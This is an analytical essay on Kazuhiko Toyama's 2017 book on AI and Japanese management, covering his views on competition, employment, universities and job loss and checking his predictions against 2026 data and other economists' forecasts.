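# Kazuhiko Toyama's 2017 book on AI and management, 『AI経営で会社は甦る』 ("AI Management Will Bring Companies Back to Life")

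## What is the book, and how does it say AI changes competition?

Kazuhiko Toyama's *AI経営で会社は甦る* ("AI Management Will Bring Companies Back to Life") is a Japanese business book about how artificial intelligence changes competition between companies. Bungeishunju published the 237-page book in March 2017 and promised readers an explanation of why Japanese firms have the advantage over American and Chinese ones, and of how companies that survive differ from companies that die. The book is clearly aimed at managers, but Toyama also has advice for government, universities and people planning a career, as Ishiwata points out in *人文学不要言説の分析* (2018). Ishiwata quotes the book at length, with page numbers, to criticise its view of the humanities.

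Toyama specializes in rescuing companies. He studied law in Tokyo and business at Stanford, worked in consulting for some years, and in 2003 became chief operating officer of the Industrial Revitalization Corporation of Japan (IRCJ), a government-backed fund. The fund bought struggling firms' debts at market price and, where needed, put in money and people (IRCJ, 2005). When it closed in 2007, Toyama founded a consultancy, Industrial Growth Platform, Inc. (IGPI), according to *Kazuhiko Toyama*, a biography from the Canadian Chamber of Commerce in Japan (CCCJ). His successor there, Muraoka, recalls in *CEO就任ご挨拶* that the founders believed Japan had money and technology but was short of management.

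By 2017 Toyama sat on the boards of Panasonic and Omron, and on government panels for regional revival and science policy. In his *意見書* ("written opinion", 2017), submitted to a financial regulator's panel that November, he wrote that he had probably played a close part in more than fifty chief-executive appointments. He therefore knew large Japanese manufacturers from the inside, but also had some stake in their looking promising.

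The book came out when Japan was discussing AI much more than using it. Kume's policy paper from the same month, *人工知能ビジネスが社会経済に与える影響とその展望* (2017), described a lively domestic debate about AI development, the institutions AI needs and its effect on work. Two years later, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body, judged in its *AI白書2019* that practical use had not spread beyond a few leading industries and that Japan was far behind the United States and China.

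Toyama divides industries into G-type and L-type, his own terms, which already appear in the subtitle of a book he published in 2014. G-type industries, such as cars and electronics, compete worldwide. L-type industries, such as shops, restaurants, buses, hospitals and care homes, serve people where they live. They are found in cities as well as rural areas, and by Toyama's figure they account for more than 70 percent of the people who work in Tokyo.

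### The third phase

Toyama writes on pages 25 and 26 that, until 2017, digital breakthroughs had mostly affected information. They created new businesses in virtual space almost immediately, but never overturned the basic economics or the set of competitors in industries that involve heat and mass, such as those that move goods or treat patients. Toyama thinks two technologies could change that. The Internet of Things (IoT), meaning physical objects with sensors and an internet connection, links software to those objects. AI then controls them or does part of what a human brain did before. If these technologies produce another revolutionary wave, Toyama concludes, it will reach nearly every industry that the earlier waves did not transform.

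The two technologies also reinforce each other. On page 51, Toyama describes a cycle in which connected devices gather data, the data improve the AI, and the AI goes back into the devices. He described the cycle again in a lecture to a study group at Japan's land ministry. In the ministry's summary of that lecture, *AI時代のグローバル経済とローカル経済* (2018), the cycle also runs in the other direction. Connected devices create openings for AI, AI finds value in data that nobody was using, and that value is a reason to connect more devices. This suggests that a manufacturer with thousands of machines in customers' hands has a source of data that a software firm lacks, provided the manufacturer can use it. But Kushida, a Stanford specialist on Silicon Valley, said in a Tokyo talk, *幻想と真実の間で揺れ動くAIによるディスラプション* (2018), that Japanese companies held masses of data but did not know what to do with it and had not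 joined it up.

In the lecture, Toyama describes three phases of the digital revolution and calls this period the third. In the 1980s, computers shrank and the industry split into layers, with separate firms making the chips and the operating systems. Power passed from IBM to Microsoft and Intel. In the second phase, from the 1990s, the internet and mobile phones spread the disruption to consumer services and electronics, and Facebook, Google, Qualcomm and Apple gained the most. Toyama names no losers for that phase, but Kushida points to Japan's mobile phone industry, whose phones were ahead of the world in the late 1990s and which the iPhone and Android destroyed about ten years later. The third phase covers transport, construction, medicine and farming, and has no winners yet.

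Toyama himself says that nobody can name the winners in advance. He told the study group that in 1992 Facebook and Google did not exist and Apple was close to bankruptcy. (Apple's crisis actually came in 1996 and 1997, but that doesn't affect his point.) This is hard to reconcile with the publisher's promise. If nobody in 1992 could have picked the winners of the second phase, nobody in 2017 could pick the winners of the third, so the case for Japanese companies can only be about their chances of winning.

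Toyama is sure that physical industries will stay physical. However far digital change reaches, he writes on page 130, the world of living people and actual goods remains what it is, and so does the essential character of the businesses in it. Ogawa, in *IoT時代は100年ぶりの経済革命* (2018), also starts from the premise that digital change is spreading from electronics to the whole economy, but he expects the main functions of finance, retail and farming to move from physical assets into cyberspace. If Ogawa is right, long experience with physical assets protects a company less each year. Much of the disagreement about Japan's prospects seems to be about whether physical industries will stay physical.

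### Why algorithms should become common property

Toyama thinks Japan's lag in AI technology, a common worry in 2017, matters little (pp. 33–34). Gifted individuals do the research, and they collaborate across countries and companies and change jobs easily, so no firm can keep the results to itself for long. The underlying methods are moving toward open source. A company that locks them inside a chip will probably end up selling the chip to anyone who wants it, as Intel did with its processors. Even the formulas may become public, and companies could then stop competing on AI technology altogether.

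The ability to put the technology into something people will buy remains scarce. On pages 72 to 79, Toyama argues that profit will go to firms that keep what a rival cannot download, such as the know-how of assembling machines or a network of local customers, and bring in the AI from outside. The consultancy Strategy& shared this hope, suggesting that a country behind in the core technology could still lead in applying it.

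The claim has two weaknesses. The first, which people could see at the time, is that companies share some things and keep others secret. In IPA's *利用動向*, a survey of how companies use AI, leading firms share trained models, data sets and algorithms, while some try to monopolise the data that matter most. Kushida made a similar point about Google, which had used technology from its subsidiary DeepMind to cool its data centres. Cooling efficiency rose by 40 percent and electricity use fell by 15 percent, but outsiders never saw the tool. In Kushida's account, such tools do eventually reach everyone as a cheap commodity, which he compares to household appliances, but by then the most advanced technology has moved further ahead.

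The Intel comparison is also weak, because it counts against Toyama's conclusion. Intel sold its processors to everyone, yet Toyama lists it among the winners of the first phase and does not list the companies that built those processors into computers. A component that anyone can buy may still earn most of the profit if only one or two firms can make it. Toyama's conclusion therefore requires algorithms to be free or nearly free, not just available to buy.

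### Large, careful firms and the smile curve

In the lecture, Toyama distinguishes fields by how much damage a mistake does. Virtual and casual fields are online businesses where a failed experiment does little damage, so the winner is whoever tries, fails and tries again fastest, usually a young, small company. Transport, construction, medicine and farming are real and serious fields. Their products are physical, an error can kill, and a company cannot simply apologise and ship a new version. Toyama infers that these changes leave Japan slightly better placed, because it has many large, earnest companies. He doesn't fully explain why, but presumably patience with testing, a long safety record and the money to support a product for decades become advantages instead of handicaps.

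"Slightly" is Toyama's own qualifier, and he immediately adds that great change is coming regardless. An example from Kushida's talk casts doubt on even this qualified claim. In October 2015, Elon Musk announced that owners of Tesla's Model S could download Autopilot, the company's driving software, that same night. Driving is a very serious field, and a young company changed it with a download, as if updating a phone app. One case settles little, but it suggests that a newcomer willing to take risks can set the direction of a serious industry while more careful firms are still testing.

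In consumer internet business, a few platforms spread across every industry. Toyama thinks this is unlikely to happen where companies sell physical things to other companies, because each industry has its own safety standards, market structure and regulation. A company that knows the rules for hospital equipment would then face little threat from one that knows the rules for trucks, or from one that knows only software.

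Toyama also expects AI to raise productivity a great deal in L-type industries, because their work consists of people serving people face to face and earlier waves of automation therefore did little for them (p. 127). In the lecture, however, he predicts a widening gap between L-type firms that can use the new networks and those that cannot.

Toyama expects the third phase to strengthen the "smile curve", the pattern in which profit along a production chain is high in design and after-sales service but low in assembly, which comes between them. Japan, he says, currently has the curve upside down, with power held by the manufacturers who do the assembling. So although careful manufacturers have the right temperament for real and serious fields, most of them are in assembly, where profit will be lowest.

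Komatsu, a Japanese maker of construction machines, illustrates Toyama's argument, though the example is Kushida's and the application of the argument to it is not Toyama's own. With partners from Silicon Valley, Komatsu manages a mining site in Australia from a city office 1,500 kilometres away. It has also used data to let beginners make a circular digging movement that once took ten years to master. In Toyama's terms, sensors on the excavators record the digging, AI learns from the record, and the machine then uses that AI to guide the next operator, whose work adds to the record. Komatsu and its competitors can all get the learning algorithm from outside. Komatsu, as a careful incumbent, has the advantage so far because competitors cannot get its record of the digging or the confidence of mine owners, who know that a runaway excavator can maim or kill someone.

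If a software company offers a control system that works on any maker's excavator, a mine owner can install it across a mixed fleet. The software company then gets the data and benefits from the cycle described on page 51 instead of Komatsu. Komatsu still builds a safe and excellent machine, but it is left with the middle of the curve while the software company has both ends. Komatsu's caution and size don't prevent this, but owning the control software and the service contract before anyone else does would.

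### Two predictions against the evidence of 2026

Taken literally, the prediction about algorithms has failed for the strongest models. At the end of 2026, the best publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models are closed, so customers can pay to use them but cannot download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind, and the best of them are Chinese. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, much as Kushida described Google doing in 2017.

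Toyama's prediction falls short partly because he wrote about algorithms and formulas, which do circulate. A trained model, however, takes enormous computing power to produce, and its owner can keep it on its own machines while selling access. The prediction holds up better for the reader Toyama had in mind than for the AI industry. An excavator stays in service for many years, and its maker can rent a closed model today or take an open one that is a few months old. Every other excavator maker can do the same, so none gains an edge from the model alone.

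The openness goes further in robotics. At the end of May 2026, the American chip company NVIDIA launched Cosmos 3, a family of open world models, which predict how physical surroundings will change. It also set up a coalition to develop them, and on 16 July it announced that 22 Japanese companies and organisations intended to join. *日立、富士通から三菱商事、三井物産までNVIDIAのフィジカルAIに大集結* (Imaizumi, 2026) lists them, including the robot makers FANUC and Yaskawa, the farm-machinery maker Kubota, Honda's research arm, Hitachi and Sony. Imaizumi blogs from a stated belief that NVIDIA's technology will enrich Japanese companies, so the enthusiasm needs discounting, but the list of companies is significant on its own. These firms plan to share the underlying models and build different products on them, which is very nearly the arrangement described on pages 33 and 34 of Toyama's book.

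But the coalition brings back the Intel problem. One of the new models, Cosmos 3 Edge, is open and lets a robot see, reason and predict its own movements on Jetson, a line of small computers that NVIDIA sells, according to the press release in Imaizumi's earlier post, *東証プライム製造業は富士通、ファナック、川崎重工などのNVIDIA CosmosフィジカルAIバンドワゴンに乗らないとどうなるのか？* (2026). The coalition also casts doubt on Toyama's forecast that physical industries would not share a platform. Farm machines, cars and factory robots may soon run on one technical base, which Imaizumi already calls a de facto common language for industrial machinery. However, each industry keeps its own safety rules, and NVIDIA does not control the customer relationship with farmers the way Google does with people who search. Toyama's forecast may well hold for finished products, but it looks doubtful for the technical layer beneath them.

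The other prediction, that AI would get into industries with heat and mass, seems to be in the early stages of coming true. In the July press release, NVIDIA reported that Japanese companies were using its technology to speed up the introduction of intelligent machines in manufacturing, transport and infrastructure. Imaizumi lists Honda's research arm, Omron and the robotics firm Mujin among those that have begun. But NVIDIA has an interest in reporting adoption because it sells the technology, and starting to use it is far from transforming an industry. Progress in factories is also weak evidence for Toyama's argument that careful firms will win in the serious fields, because a packing robot's mistakes are much less dangerous than a self-driving truck's. These examples still complicate the hope about Japan, since the Japanese machines rely on American AI.

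At the end of 2026, Japan is strong in machines and weak in using AI. In *｢日本版エヌビディア｣は探す必要ナシ* (2026), an article for investors, 桶井 and 新川 see the country's strength in supplying the parts that serve as robots' senses, muscles, joints and nerves, but leave open who will take the lead. Supplying parts can be profitable, as Intel showed, if the parts are hard to replace. A sponsored conference report from 日経ビジネス電子版, *AIは産業革命、問われる経営トップの覚悟* (2026), puts Japanese organisations well behind American ones in using AI. The sponsors sell AI services and so have an interest in that conclusion, but IPA, which had no such interest, reached the same one in 2019.

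The government has adopted something close to Toyama's data cycle as policy. At the start of 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would use decades of operating data from its factories and services to develop physical AI, AI that runs robots and other machines. The Institute of Geoeconomics asks in *Japan's manufacturing sector and the race for physical AI* whether Japan still has time. Toyama now describes the danger more bluntly than he did in 2017. In a recent dialogue in Hitachi's online magazine, he says Japan still has an advantage in making hardware, but warns that if others take the lead in a software-driven world, Japanese manufacturers cannot avoid becoming their subcontractors.

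## How does it say Japanese companies and universities must change?

Toyama expects every company to have the same algorithms, so he first advises firms to keep their own strengths and get the AI from outside. According to Ishiwata's summary of pages 72 to 79, a firm can either bring in the technology or hire away people who can apply it. This is open innovation, in which a firm develops products with outside technology and people instead of relying on its own laboratories.

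Daikin, which makes air conditioners, has since done something very close to this. The communications ministry's annual white paper, *令和8年版情報通信白書* (2026), describes the case. Daikin's service engineers wear cameras from another company, Fairy Devices, while they inspect and repair machines. An AI agent that Daikin developed checks the footage for missed steps and alerts the engineer by phone. Daikin and Hitachi have also built an agent that diagnoses faults in factory equipment, using Daikin's drawings and maintenance records. Hitachi could presumably sell similar technology to Daikin's competitors, but those companies would have to supply their own records.

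On page 236, Toyama lists six traits that Japanese firms and their staff must absorb down to their genes: openness, diversity, discontinuity, flexibility, speed and decisiveness. He says this will determine whether a firm carries out the creative destruction of the third phase or suffers it.

Most of the list follows from Toyama's account of competition. Openness and diversity matter because the technology and many of the people come from outside, and an AI engineer from a start-up will differ from someone who joined the firm at 22 and expects to retire from it. Discontinuity matters because the third phase can change who a company's competitors are, so slightly improving last year's product may not help. Flexibility, speed and decisiveness matter because nobody can name the winners in advance, so a firm has to notice early when it has bet wrongly and then act.

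These are the habits of a start-up, though, and Toyama also thinks large, careful firms are slightly better placed where mistakes can kill. Both claims can hold only if a firm is careful about its products and quick about everything else, especially which businesses to own. Kimura, a partner at Toyama's consultancy, gives two examples in *深化からはじめる「両利きの経営」のススメ* (2025). In 2019 Omron decided to sell its car-parts business, which had sales of 130 billion yen and a return on invested capital of more than 10 percent. Panasonic made a similar decision in 2024. Both businesses were profitable, but the companies reportedly thought another owner would do better with them.

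### Two employment systems

Toyama wants companies to stop employing everyone on the same terms (pp. 201–202). He borrows "one country, two systems", China's formula for Hong Kong. One system would cover the few people who can compete worldwide, meaning excellent engineers and a handful of managers able to lead them. He compares them to the tennis player Kei Nishikori and the golfer Hideki Matsuyama. The other would cover everyone who works locally. Toyama thinks treating the two groups alike makes everybody unhappy.

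The split follows from the distinction between G-type and L-type industries, but Toyama also gives a less obvious reason for it. When a Japanese company expands abroad, people who grew up there know the customers and business habits better than a manager sent from Japan, so only an exceptional manager is worth sending. A merely good one has no advantage abroad and, after years of preparing for a global career, is poorly prepared for work at home. Toyama's argument about mobile researchers also implies that a firm can't pay the best of them on a salary scale that rises with age, because it has to match what they could earn elsewhere.

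Toyama insists that local work isn't second-rate, because local life has its own values and its own kind of excellence (pp. 215–216). He admits that he once believed everyone had to become "global talent". But a separate system for local work can easily end up with less funding.

Toyama's later work answers this worry better than his praise of local life does. His slides dated 6 February 2026, *AX（AIトランスフォーメーション）・ホワイトカラー消滅時代の働き方*, define value-added labour productivity as the value a business adds, roughly its gross profit, divided by the hours worked. Multiplying this by the share that goes to workers gives roughly the hourly wage. A bus company that uses AI to run the same routes with fewer hours of work can therefore pay more per hour, if it can keep its fares up and its owners pass on the gain. The formula does not guarantee that they will, although a shortage of drivers would push them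 to do so.

### The end of the central laboratory

Many large manufacturers used to run a central laboratory, where their own scientists worked on products for the distant future. Toyama thinks companies can't keep this up, for two reasons (pp. 181–182). In an age of open innovation, a closed organisation cannot keep excellent researchers. Stricter corporate governance also gives more say to investors who want quick results, so companies struggle to justify research that may take ten or twenty years. He argues that basic research is a public good, and that universities and public institutes should do it instead of single firms taking the risk in closed laboratories. He proposes that companies move research departments they can no longer support to the University of Tokyo, Kyoto University and the Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech).

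The first reason looks weaker now than it did in 2017, because the best AI models come from huge, closed corporate laboratories that employ many of the world's leading AI researchers. The second reason holds up better, at least for the firms Toyama had in mind. Shareholders in an excavator maker have little incentive to wait twenty years for a discovery that a competitor may end up using.

Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they have paid for it. Private firms therefore tend to underpay for it, which is the usual argument for public funding. Toyama accepts this premise but wants universities to raise more of the money themselves.

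Toyama develops this argument in reply to Yoshinori Ohsumi, a Tokyo Tech cell biologist who won the 2016 Nobel Prize in medicine. Ohsumi had warned that Japan was neglecting basic research with no immediate use because the government was cutting the operating grants that universities can spend as they like, while competitive grants grew. Toyama answers on pages 185 and 186 that the state is short of money and that waiting for it to pay solves nothing. He argues that universities should earn more and put the proceeds into basic research, since they can spend their earnings however they like. Stanford and MIT, he writes, have strong basic research and liberal arts because they make money in many ways.

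This reply is better than it may first appear, because it proposes another source of the unrestricted money Ohsumi worried about losing. But a company that pays for a joint project wants the results of that project, so the university can spend freely only what is left over. Shareholders' impatience was Toyama's reason for giving up on the central laboratory, and a university that depends on company contracts will feel it too. Even Stanford and MIT rely heavily on American federal research grants.

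A project at Rohto, a Japanese drug maker, is an example of what such partnerships produce. According to the white paper, Rohto announced a trial in December 2025 of AI agents that will help manage its stock, production and deliveries. The agents use technology from Fujitsu and a digital model of factories and transport that Rohto developed with the Institute of Science Tokyo, the university formed when Tokyo Tech merged with a medical university in 2024. The project closely fits Toyama's call for companies and universities to work together. But it is applied research on supply chains, and it would have to earn much more than it costs before it could fund basic research like Ohsumi's.

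### AI with a sense of humour

Toyama wants research tied to business, and he is fiercest about this on pages 66 and 67. At a state-organised symposium, a senior figure from a national research institute had argued that Japan would never catch up on the current path and should therefore develop its own, more human kind of AI, with laughter, emotions and senses. Toyama was appalled, and called the researchers behind such ideas defeatist has-beens.

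Toyama wrote that he saw no prospect of profit in the idea and could not see why anyone would spend large amounts of tax on it. He also objected on moral grounds that replacing the most human part of human beings with a machine could be a blasphemy against humanity and a trespass on the soul. He did not object to scholars studying the brain for its own sake, but he wanted new money to go to deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. In his view, deep learning had already crossed the "valley of death" between a laboratory result and a product that sells, so research and business could now speed each other up, with the Japanese economy as the testing ground.

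Toyama was right about the method, since machines that can hold a natural conversation came out of deep learning and Japan didn't need a separate national route to them. He was less right about their commercial value, because there is a market for machines with a human manner. The communications ministry reports that Gen-AX, a SoftBank subsidiary, offers companies an AI telephone operator that talks to customers in natural speech.

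The moral objection is harder to assess, partly because Toyama doesn't say how far it goes. He welcomes care robots on page 60, and a robot that lifts an old man out of bed should notice when he is frightened. If the objection is only to machines having feelings or pretending to have them, then recognising fear is acceptable and most commercial uses are unaffected. But if it covers any machine that takes over emotional work from people, it conflicts with part of his own programme, even where the business would be profitable.

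### Did the companies change?

Kimura thinks Japanese companies have changed too little. In 2013 he contributed to a book, edited by Toyama, that blamed weak profits on bottom-up management and a "curse" of endless mutual adjustment. In 2025 he judged that neither had changed much. He recalls seeing, about ten years earlier, a corporate planner's diary entry for the meeting before the meeting before the meeting before the board meeting. Kimura's firm sells services to fix these problems, so his diagnosis needs independent support.

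The newest official evidence is the IPA's *DX動向2026* (2026), which surveyed 1,799 Japanese companies between April and June 2026. Of these, 75.7 percent were pursuing digital transformation (DX), the rebuilding of a business around digital technology. The share was 98.7 percent among companies with more than 1,000 employees and 41.6 percent among those with 100 or fewer. Of the companies pursuing DX, 60.8 percent saw results. Of the companies that saw results, 70.9 percent had cut costs, but only 17.9 percent had raised sales and 19.6 percent had raised profits.

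The same is true of AI, to an even greater degree. IPA found that 58.0 percent of companies were using AI or trying it out. Of those that saw some effect, 91.6 percent reported faster or more efficient work and 3.9 percent reported higher sales or profits. Most companies use AI to summarise, translate and write documents. Only 10.9 percent of those using or considering it use it to improve their own products and services, where Toyama expected the profit to be.

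The white paper has a much higher figure for use. In its survey, 86.4 percent of Japanese firms used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) for at least one task, up from 55.2 percent a year earlier. The two surveys don't really conflict. The ministry's contractor questioned managers at firms with ten or more employees that had already begun to digitise, as the notes on its method explain, whereas IPA also counted firms that had never started. The ministry's survey is most useful for comparing countries:

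| Percent of firms, early 2026 | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for at least one task | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 98.1 |
| Have a company-wide effort to transform the business with it | 21.5 | 35.6 | 20.7 | 40.9 |
| Have no organised effort | 27.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Train it on company data or link it to a company database* | 24.5 | 57.2 | 54.4 | 73.0 |

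*Only firms with an organised effort.

Japan has nearly caught up in using the tools, and it matches Germany in company-wide efforts. The last two rows are less favourable to Toyama's case for Japan, which depends on machines that produce data and AI that learns from that data. Only about a quarter of even the better-organised Japanese firms have connected generative AI to their own data. For each business function the ministry asked about, only about 6 to 12 percent of Japanese firms had rebuilt the work around AI, with manufacturing at 6 percent.

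The surveys also cover some of the six traits. IPA found that few companies felt they respected risk-takers. It also found that 54.0 percent encouraged staff to learn new skills but only 32.3 percent reflected high skills in pay, so the market wages that Toyama's global track would need are still far from normal. Openness looks more promising. *デジタルトランスフォーメーション調査2026の分析* (2026), by the economy ministry and IPA, compares listed companies that the government has singled out for DX with companies that hold no DX certificate, and cooperation with other companies was among the largest differences. But only 289 of about 3,800 listed companies answered, and the government probably picks its leaders partly for habits like this one.

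### From DX to AX

In his 2026 slides, Toyama calls these years a "DX defeat" and asks whether Japanese companies can now leapfrog their rivals through AI transformation (AX), as some poor countries skipped landlines for mobile phones. DX relied on software and the specialists who could handle it, but Toyama expects AX to bring a layer of AI that anyone can use in ordinary language, and he thinks its effects will be of a different order. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party also uses the term AX in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), to mean redesigning the whole of society on the assumption that AI exists.

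Two weeks before the date on the slides, Bungeishunju published Toyama's 『日本経済AI成長戦略』 ("AI Growth Strategy for the Japanese Economy"), with the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo as supervising editor. The publisher's summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue says the book explains how to make money with AI and what Japan's winning move might be. That is slightly more cautious than the publisher's claim for the 2017 book.

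Toyama keeps much of his 2017 argument. He still suggests that software will become a commodity and that the advantage will lie in using machines and people to carry out in the physical world what AI has worked out. He still uses the smile curve, now with the makers of advanced AI and chips at one end, the companies that run physical AI at the other, and existing firms in the low-profit middle. He still wants companies to remake themselves from top to bottom.

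But his hopes have moved from large manufacturers towards small and medium-sized firms in local services, whose work is mostly physical. He also relies heavily on Japan's shortage of workers, which he argues lets the country raise productivity without putting people out of work, as saving labour may do in most countries. Japan has plenty of room to improve. In 2023 it produced 56.8 dollars of value per hour worked, against 97.7 in the United States, and ranked 29th of 38 rich countries. In 2017 Toyama told firms to hire away people who could apply AI, but in 2026 he wonders whether digital specialists will be the first to lose their jobs.

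The idea that companies can skip DX and go straight to AX is doubtful. If they could, those that had neglected DX should be taking up AI about as fast as the rest, but IPA found that they are not. Of companies pursuing DX across the whole firm, 70.8 percent had introduced AI, while the most common answer among companies not pursuing DX was that they were interested but had no plans. Size probably explains some of this, since large companies do more of both, but that doesn't help Toyama's case, because his hopes now rest on small companies. Small firms may adopt AI once it needs no specialists at all. Toyama has a stake in that outcome, because he chairs Japan Platform of Industrial Transformation, a company that buys into regional bus operators, hotels and small manufacturers. It has no plan to sell them, so it can wait longer for results than the investors who, in his account, put an end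 to the central laboratory.

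## Which jobs and businesses does it say AI threatens?

Toyama thinks AI threatens office work more than face-to-face service work. In a passage Ishiwata quotes from pages 228 and 229, he imagines people who drill calculation and memorisation for sixteen years, from primary school to university, then start work and hear that machines do all that. He calls this rather pitiful and likely to leave people feeling betrayed, and says Japan must urgently rethink an education system that still turns out white-collar workers in bulk. By white-collar workers he chiefly means salaried office generalists at large Japanese companies.

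Toyama expects local services to fare better, because their work stays physical (p. 130) and AI can raise their productivity greatly (p. 127). His examples include remote medicine, care robots, kitchen robots and safe self-driving vehicles (p. 60).

This reasoning has a gap. A kitchen robot makes a restaurant more productive by reducing the hours its staff spend cooking, so the industries that gain most from automation could also shed the most workers, even if people still do the core of the work.

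In the book, Toyama expects AI to create enough jobs in the long run to make up for those it eliminates, as he says cars did. When cars replaced carriages, coachmen, grooms and carriage builders may have lost their jobs, but cars created work for drivers, mechanics, factory workers and petrol-station staff. In his 2018 lecture, according to the land ministry's summary, he gave more attention to the people who lost work. He said Henry Ford's production system made cars about a hundred times cheaper, carriages disappeared from American towns, and a great many people must have lost their jobs.

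Cars created many jobs because people bought far more of them once prices fell, and because coachmen could learn to drive them. AI will repeat this pattern only if people want much more of whatever it makes cheap, and if supplying it takes skills that displaced workers can learn but machines can't. Even if new jobs appear in the "long run", they may come after a fifty-year-old clerk has retired.

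### What people should learn instead

Toyama predicts that the new jobs will come from whatever people find pleasant, and he wants schools and vocational courses to teach the abilities those jobs require. He had been much more specific at an education ministry panel in 2014, where he proposed that literature departments replace Shakespeare with the English and local history needed for tourism. Business students would learn bookkeeping and accounting software instead of Michael Porter's theories of strategy. Law students would get an estate agent's qualification or a licence to drive a bus, and engineering students would learn to run the machine tools that Toyota uses. In the 2017 book, the few people headed for global careers take a different route, through an American secondary school to a master's or doctorate at MIT or Harvard (pp. 206–214).

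Toyama wrote in 2017 that people who live and work locally hardly use English, and that translation AI was improving so fast that they might not need to learn a foreign language even to serve tourists (p. 216). That seems right for a hotel desk, where staff can now use a phone to interpret. But it also removes much of the reason for the English course he had proposed three years earlier.

In *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* (2026), Hoshino, an economist at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, expects a large surplus of accounting clerks, so bookkeeping also looks like a poor choice of training. A bus licence still looks useful, because Hoshino expects Japan to remain short of drivers if only software AI spreads. Training for a single task is useful only until a machine can do that task, so the training Toyama wants would have to be short, cheap and available throughout a career.

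He seems to accept at least the last part. In the lecture he points out that local employers hire people for a particular job and often lose them, so no single firm has much reason to pay for training that will benefit the next employer. He therefore wants Japan to treat continuing training as something like a public good, with a large role for the public sector.

### Which businesses should close

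Toyama expects local firms that cannot use the new technology to fall behind, and he would not rescue them. He argued in the lecture that wages, equipment and service all improve if these firms close or merge into stronger ones. A higher minimum wage would speed this up. It gives every firm a reason to raise productivity, and he thinks those that still cannot pay it should leave the market.

Toyama expects deregulation alone to produce ruinous competition and abusive workplaces, so he would tighten labour and safety rules. He would also help owners without a successor close their businesses gently.

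Merging weak firms into strong ones works only where a stronger firm is nearby, and in a sparsely populated area the weak bus company may be the only one. Toyama suggests relaxing competition law in such cases, because losing the bus service worries him more than a monopoly raising fares. His investment company already owns regional bus operators, so it would be a natural buyer in the mergers he recommends.

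Toyama is more pessimistic about factory jobs outside the big cities. Manufacturers have been closing the plants that regional towns once worked to attract, and he thinks no policy can reverse this, since it is happening in countries like Germany too. He says any new mass-production plant will have no workers. He expects companies that compete globally to have a tiny elite and a large majority who work in local sales offices and dealerships. The old middle class, he thinks, will survive only in big infrastructure firms such as power and rail companies.

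He envisions replacing that middle class with couples in their forties who live in regional towns, with a joint income of 7 million yen, parents nearby and a twenty-minute commute. Some might maintain roads and bridges, which he thinks offers steady local work and suits digital tools better than building new ones.

### The argument from the labour shortage

Toyama later responded to the fear of job losses by arguing that Japan's labour shortage removes the trade-off between productivity and jobs. In his 2026 slides, he calls the shortage structural and permanent. The number of workers is falling much faster than demand, presumably because retired people still need buses, food and care. An employer who buys a machine is therefore filling a post that would have stayed empty.

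His formula for wages is value added per hour times the workers' share. In an invented example, a laundry has five employees, who each work 2,000 hours a year. It adds 30 million yen of value, or 3,000 yen per hour worked, and 60 percent of that goes to the staff, so the average wage is 1,800 yen an hour. One employee retires and nobody applies for the job. The owner installs folding machines, and the remaining four people do the same work in 8,000 hours. Without anyone losing a job, value added per hour rises to 3,750 yen and the average wage rises by a quarter to 2,250 yen.

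The formula is true more or less by definition, so it cannot show that wages will rise. For wages to rise, the laundry has to keep its customers and prices. If competitors buy the same machines and a price war cuts value added to 24 million yen, productivity falls back to 3,000 yen an hour and the wage to 1,800 yen.

The staff also need enough bargaining power to keep their share. If it drops to 48 percent, the wage is again 1,800 yen and the whole gain goes to the owner, who has to pay for the machines out of it. Toyama acknowledged this condition in the lecture when he said that wages rise if the division is fair. A labor shortage helps workers insist on a fair share because they can threaten to leave, provided another employer is within reach.

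The hardest condition to meet is that workers can move to other jobs. If the laundry's fifth employee is 45 and has no plans to retire, she needs a vacancy she can fill, close to home and at similar pay. In *AI が進展すると人は仕事を失うのか* (2026), the economist Miyamoto reports joint research with Kudoh that found AI does less harm, and more good, where workers change industries and occupations easily. Miyamoto adds that Japan's labour market is less fluid than most and that people who lose a job there tend to struggle to find another.

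Large employers around the world expect this kind of difficulty. Noishi's *AIは仕事を「減らす」のではなく「組み替える」* (2026) summarises the World Economic Forum's latest survey of these employers, who expect clerical jobs to shrink and farming, construction, nursing and food service to add the most jobs. If the world's workforce were 100 people, 64 would need training by 2032. Employers expect to retrain 19 of them for a different job and expect 14 to get no training.

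### Inoue's opposite forecast

In 2016, a year before Toyama's book, the same publisher released a much darker one by the economist Tomohiro Inoue, 『人工知能と経済の未来』 ("Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy"), which is summarised in Inoue's slides *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*. The book predicted general-purpose AI around 2030, which Inoue defines as AI able to do most of what an average worker can do on a computer. It said explosive growth would then be possible, but so would severe unemployment and a deflationary slump, because people without wages could not buy what the machines produced. Inoue concluded that Japan would need a basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone; the slides use 70,000 yen a month as an example.

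Inoue's account of how technology destroys jobs also explains when the carriage analogy works. Automation lowers the price of a product. If people respond by buying much more of it, employment holds up, but if they buy only a little more, workers have to go elsewhere. In the past they went from farms to factories and from factories to services. Inoue worries that general-purpose AI will already be doing the work in whatever sector they turn to next. Inoue also thinks jobs are not much safer when a tool only assists people, because a team that works twice as fast on the same amount of work needs half as many members.

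Inoue also expects care, nursing and hotel work to be among the last human jobs, along with creative work and management. The two disagree mainly about how many people such work can employ. Toyama thinks Japan will be short of workers for these jobs indefinitely, while Inoue expects only a small part of the population to be working in 2050. Inoue also expects general-purpose robots to threaten manual jobs, possibly from the 2030s.

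In 2013, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne made the most famous estimate in this debate, that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. A later estimate for Japan was 49 percent. As Miyamoto explains, Frey and Osborne had experts label 70 occupations as easy or hard to automate, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702. This method treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Other researchers used OECD survey data on the tasks people actually do and estimated 9 percent for the United States. Both American estimates predate generative AI, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

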